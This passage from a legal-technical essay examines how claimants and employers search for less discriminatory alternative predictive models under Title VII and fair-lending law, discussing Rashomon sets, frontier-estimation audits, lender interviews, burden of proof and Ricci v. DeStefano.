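| Random forest, seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

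All four searches reduced the gap, but most of the reductions were small. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already small, no search reduced it reliably. The last column shows that, with random forests, the developer usually passed over a model that turned out to be fairer, so in litigation, having rejected such a model is poor evidence of bad faith.

### How much fairer an equally accurate model could be

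Retraining produces only a small part of the range of possible models. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose expected accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. They counted each way of assigning yes or no to N people as a model. For large N, the set contains roughly B^N models, where B rises from 1 towards 2 as the tolerance increases. If B were 1.1, the set would contain about 14,000 models for 100 people and more than 10⁴¹ for 1,000.

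Reversing the best model's decision about someone with a probability p of success lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1| / N, where N is the number of applicants, so changing borderline decisions lowers it very little. If 1,000 people apply, half from each group, selecting 50 more members of Group 2, each with a 45% chance of success, would lower expected accuracy by half a percentage point and narrow the gap in selection rates by 10 percentage points.

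Dai and colleagues used this to find the fairest model in the set for each of three datasets. On the German credit records and a large collection of health records, they could eliminate the gap in selection rates while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On the census records, eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points. Models drawn at random from the same set were much less fair. Taking the fairest of about 40 random models would have cut the gap in the credit data by 46%, at a tolerance of 2 points, but random draws from the whole set did little to reduce the gap in the health data.

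These results are best treated as an upper limit, because many of the models in the set are arbitrary lists of decisions that no training procedure would produce. The method for finding the fairest model also uses people's group membership to decide whose result to change, which an employer may not be allowed to do.

### Estimating from outside whether an alternative exists

Few claimants can afford to train hundreds of large models, and employers are reluctant to hand over the data. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating whether an alternative model exists, without having to build one. They look for the Pareto frontier, a curve showing the lowest prediction error achievable at each level of disparity. If the employer's model is well above the curve, some other model has a smaller disparity and no more error.

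The claimant trains small models with different penalties for treating the groups differently, plots each model's error against its disparity, and fits a curve to the best results. The curve contains a term for the size of the model, N, and the amount of training data, D:

C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄

The C's are constants that the claimant estimates from the small models. If C₃ is 0.5, a model with 100 times as many parameters has a second term one tenth as large. The claimant can therefore predict the curve for models as large as the employer's. The employer would have to provide test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D, which is much less than an attribution expert would need.

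The full formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues write that seven small models could be enough to fit it. Their experiments used far more, with three runs at each of 100 penalty settings. They tested the method on 10,000 artificial records and varied the model's size but not the amount of data. The predicted curves were close to the observed ones, though several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

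The paper describes the method as conservative, because the real frontier can only be lower than the one a claimant finds. That is true of the small models but less certain for a prediction about a large one, because the prediction depends on the formula being right. The paper also suggests that a claimant might choose a curve below all the observed points, which would make the employer's model look worse. The method also measures the gap in average scores, so it leaves out the threshold.

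A court given only this estimate would have no alternative model to examine. Cen and colleagues suggest that the estimate could instead support a claimant's request for more data and access. That seems the best use for it until somebody has tested the method on real applicants.

### What lenders do in practice

American lenders have looked for less discriminatory models for years, partly because financial regulators can inspect lenders without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders search for these models.

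Lenders typically review features one at a time to guard against disparate treatment. Some sort variables into red (forbidden), yellow (needing further analysis) and green lists. For disparate impact, they test the whole model's output, often by comparing the groups' approval rates. One lender instead checks whether the model's predictions would widen historical differences in default rates, and considers the model low-risk if they would not.

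When a test reveals a disparity, most of the interviewees' firms remove one feature, retrain the model, and see whether the gap shrinks. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. FinRegLab's results with dropped features give little reason to expect much from removing features, and an engineer who had also worked as a regulator called it "an old school method" that no longer works.

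Almost all interviewees at regulated lenders believed they had to test their models. One lawyer said regulators also expected lenders to search for alternatives and document the search. But nobody could point to a rule on how much performance a lender should give up, and another lawyer doubted the law required unprofitable decisions. That lawyer's firm often didn't test conventional models because it was confident it could justify them. Several people described searches whose main purpose was to produce a file for the regulator.

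The sample included no small lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' programmes favourably, so the interviews are better evidence of what firms do than of how often they do it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact liability from its regulation on equal credit, although Black and colleagues note that this doesn't settle what the underlying statute prohibits.

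### Who has to find the alternative, and how good it must be

Black and colleagues (2024) propose that employers should have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before deployment. This would shift some of the work of finding an alternative from the claimant to the employer. In support, they cite appeals court decisions from the early 1970s, such as *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), which treated the lack of an acceptable alternative as part of the employer's defence. When they wrote, no court had ruled on whether a duty to search applies to algorithms, and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion would leave the burden with the claimant.

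The proposed duty would only require a firm to take reasonable steps to search for alternative models and record why it stopped. The firm would not have to prove that no suitable alternative exists, which employers object is impossible. It already has the data and the training code, and the experiments by Hays and colleagues suggest that a short search can be useful. Repeating the work from outside would be far more expensive for a claimant.

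The standard for an equally effective alternative is also unsettled. In 2020 HUD wrote that a defendant need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs". In 2023 it wrote that some extra cost would not automatically rule out an alternative. Black and colleagues would treat two models as equivalent if the organisation using them would notice no practical difference.

A firm's other decisions are good evidence of how large a loss in performance it would notice. One person in the lending interviews described modellers who would not accept a score of 0.49 instead of 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. This person asked why a lender that lets a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

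### Choosing a model by its effect on groups

A more serious objection is that choosing a model because of its racial outcomes is disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful without a strong basis in evidence that the city would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Cen and colleagues cite the case as one reason employers hesitate to look for alternative models.

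Black and colleagues reply that a search can train the candidate models without group data and use that data only to test them, and that the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. *Ricci* does not rule this out. The Court objected to throwing out results after people had taken the exam, but it accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test fairly before giving it.

The reply is weaker when the search is very thorough. One lawyer in the lending interviews said that running a bias check 150 times becomes a "backhanded way" of using demographic data, so the lender limits the number of runs. The reply also doesn't apply to the method that Dai and colleagues used to find the fairest model, which changes decisions according to group. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The safest search compares a moderate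 number of models, all built without group data, before anyone has applied. Even that search might not satisfy a court that adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of disparate impact.

A known cause would help the employer here by giving it a reason for the change that is unrelated to race. For example, a firm could stop penalising employment gaps because they don't predict performance. If it instead picked the 37th of 60 seeds, its only reason would be the group outcomes.

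### What an alternative leaves unexplained

In the two-feature model, the employer could halve the 30-point disparity by ignoring employment gaps, or by lowering the threshold so that applicants need only one of the two features. If either version predicted performance as well as the original, it would prove that half of the disparity was avoidable. But the first version suggests that the cause was the treatment of employment gaps, and the second suggests that it was the threshold. An alternative shows what would happen if the whole model were different, and several alternatives can be equally good while pointing to different causes.

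A practice can also cause a disparity when no good alternative to it exists. If a job requires heavy lifting, a strength test may plainly cause a disparity between men and women even though no other test works as well. A claimant who challenged the test would have identified the right practice but would still lose.

Sometimes the claimant has to find the cause before looking for an alternative model. A claimant who suspects the recorded label must challenge it directly, because searches measure accuracy against that label. In the health care case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a search for models that predicted cost equally well could have rejected one that predicted illness, because it would have looked less accurate. Laufer and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the label is sound.

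Finding a model that is better for the group also does not show that a particular applicant would have been selected. Dai and colleagues found that, at a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a random model in the Rashomon set reversed between 5% and 12% of the best model's decisions, depending on the data, so most people would have had the same result under either model. A rejected applicant who wants compensation would need to run their own application through the alternative model.

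The wording of Title VII gives claimants one argument that they need not name a cause. Section 2000e-2(k)(1)(A) makes an employer liable if it uses an unjustified practice that causes a disparate impact, "or" if it refuses to adopt an alternative. The requirement to identify a specific practice refers expressly only to the first ground. However, the statute also says that the concept of an alternative must follow the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. At that time, under *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), courts considered alternatives only at the third step, after proof of a discriminatory effect, and they still follow that order.

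Testing alternative models can therefore replace attribution only if the court accepts the whole model as the challenged practice, as Kim and Eisler argue it should. The claimant can then use the alternative at the third step without explaining the model's parts. If the court requires a narrower practice, the most useful alternative differs from the employer's model in a single decision, such as the choice of label, and keeps the data and other settings the same. Comparing the two models measures the effect of that decision and shows that the employer could have decided otherwise.
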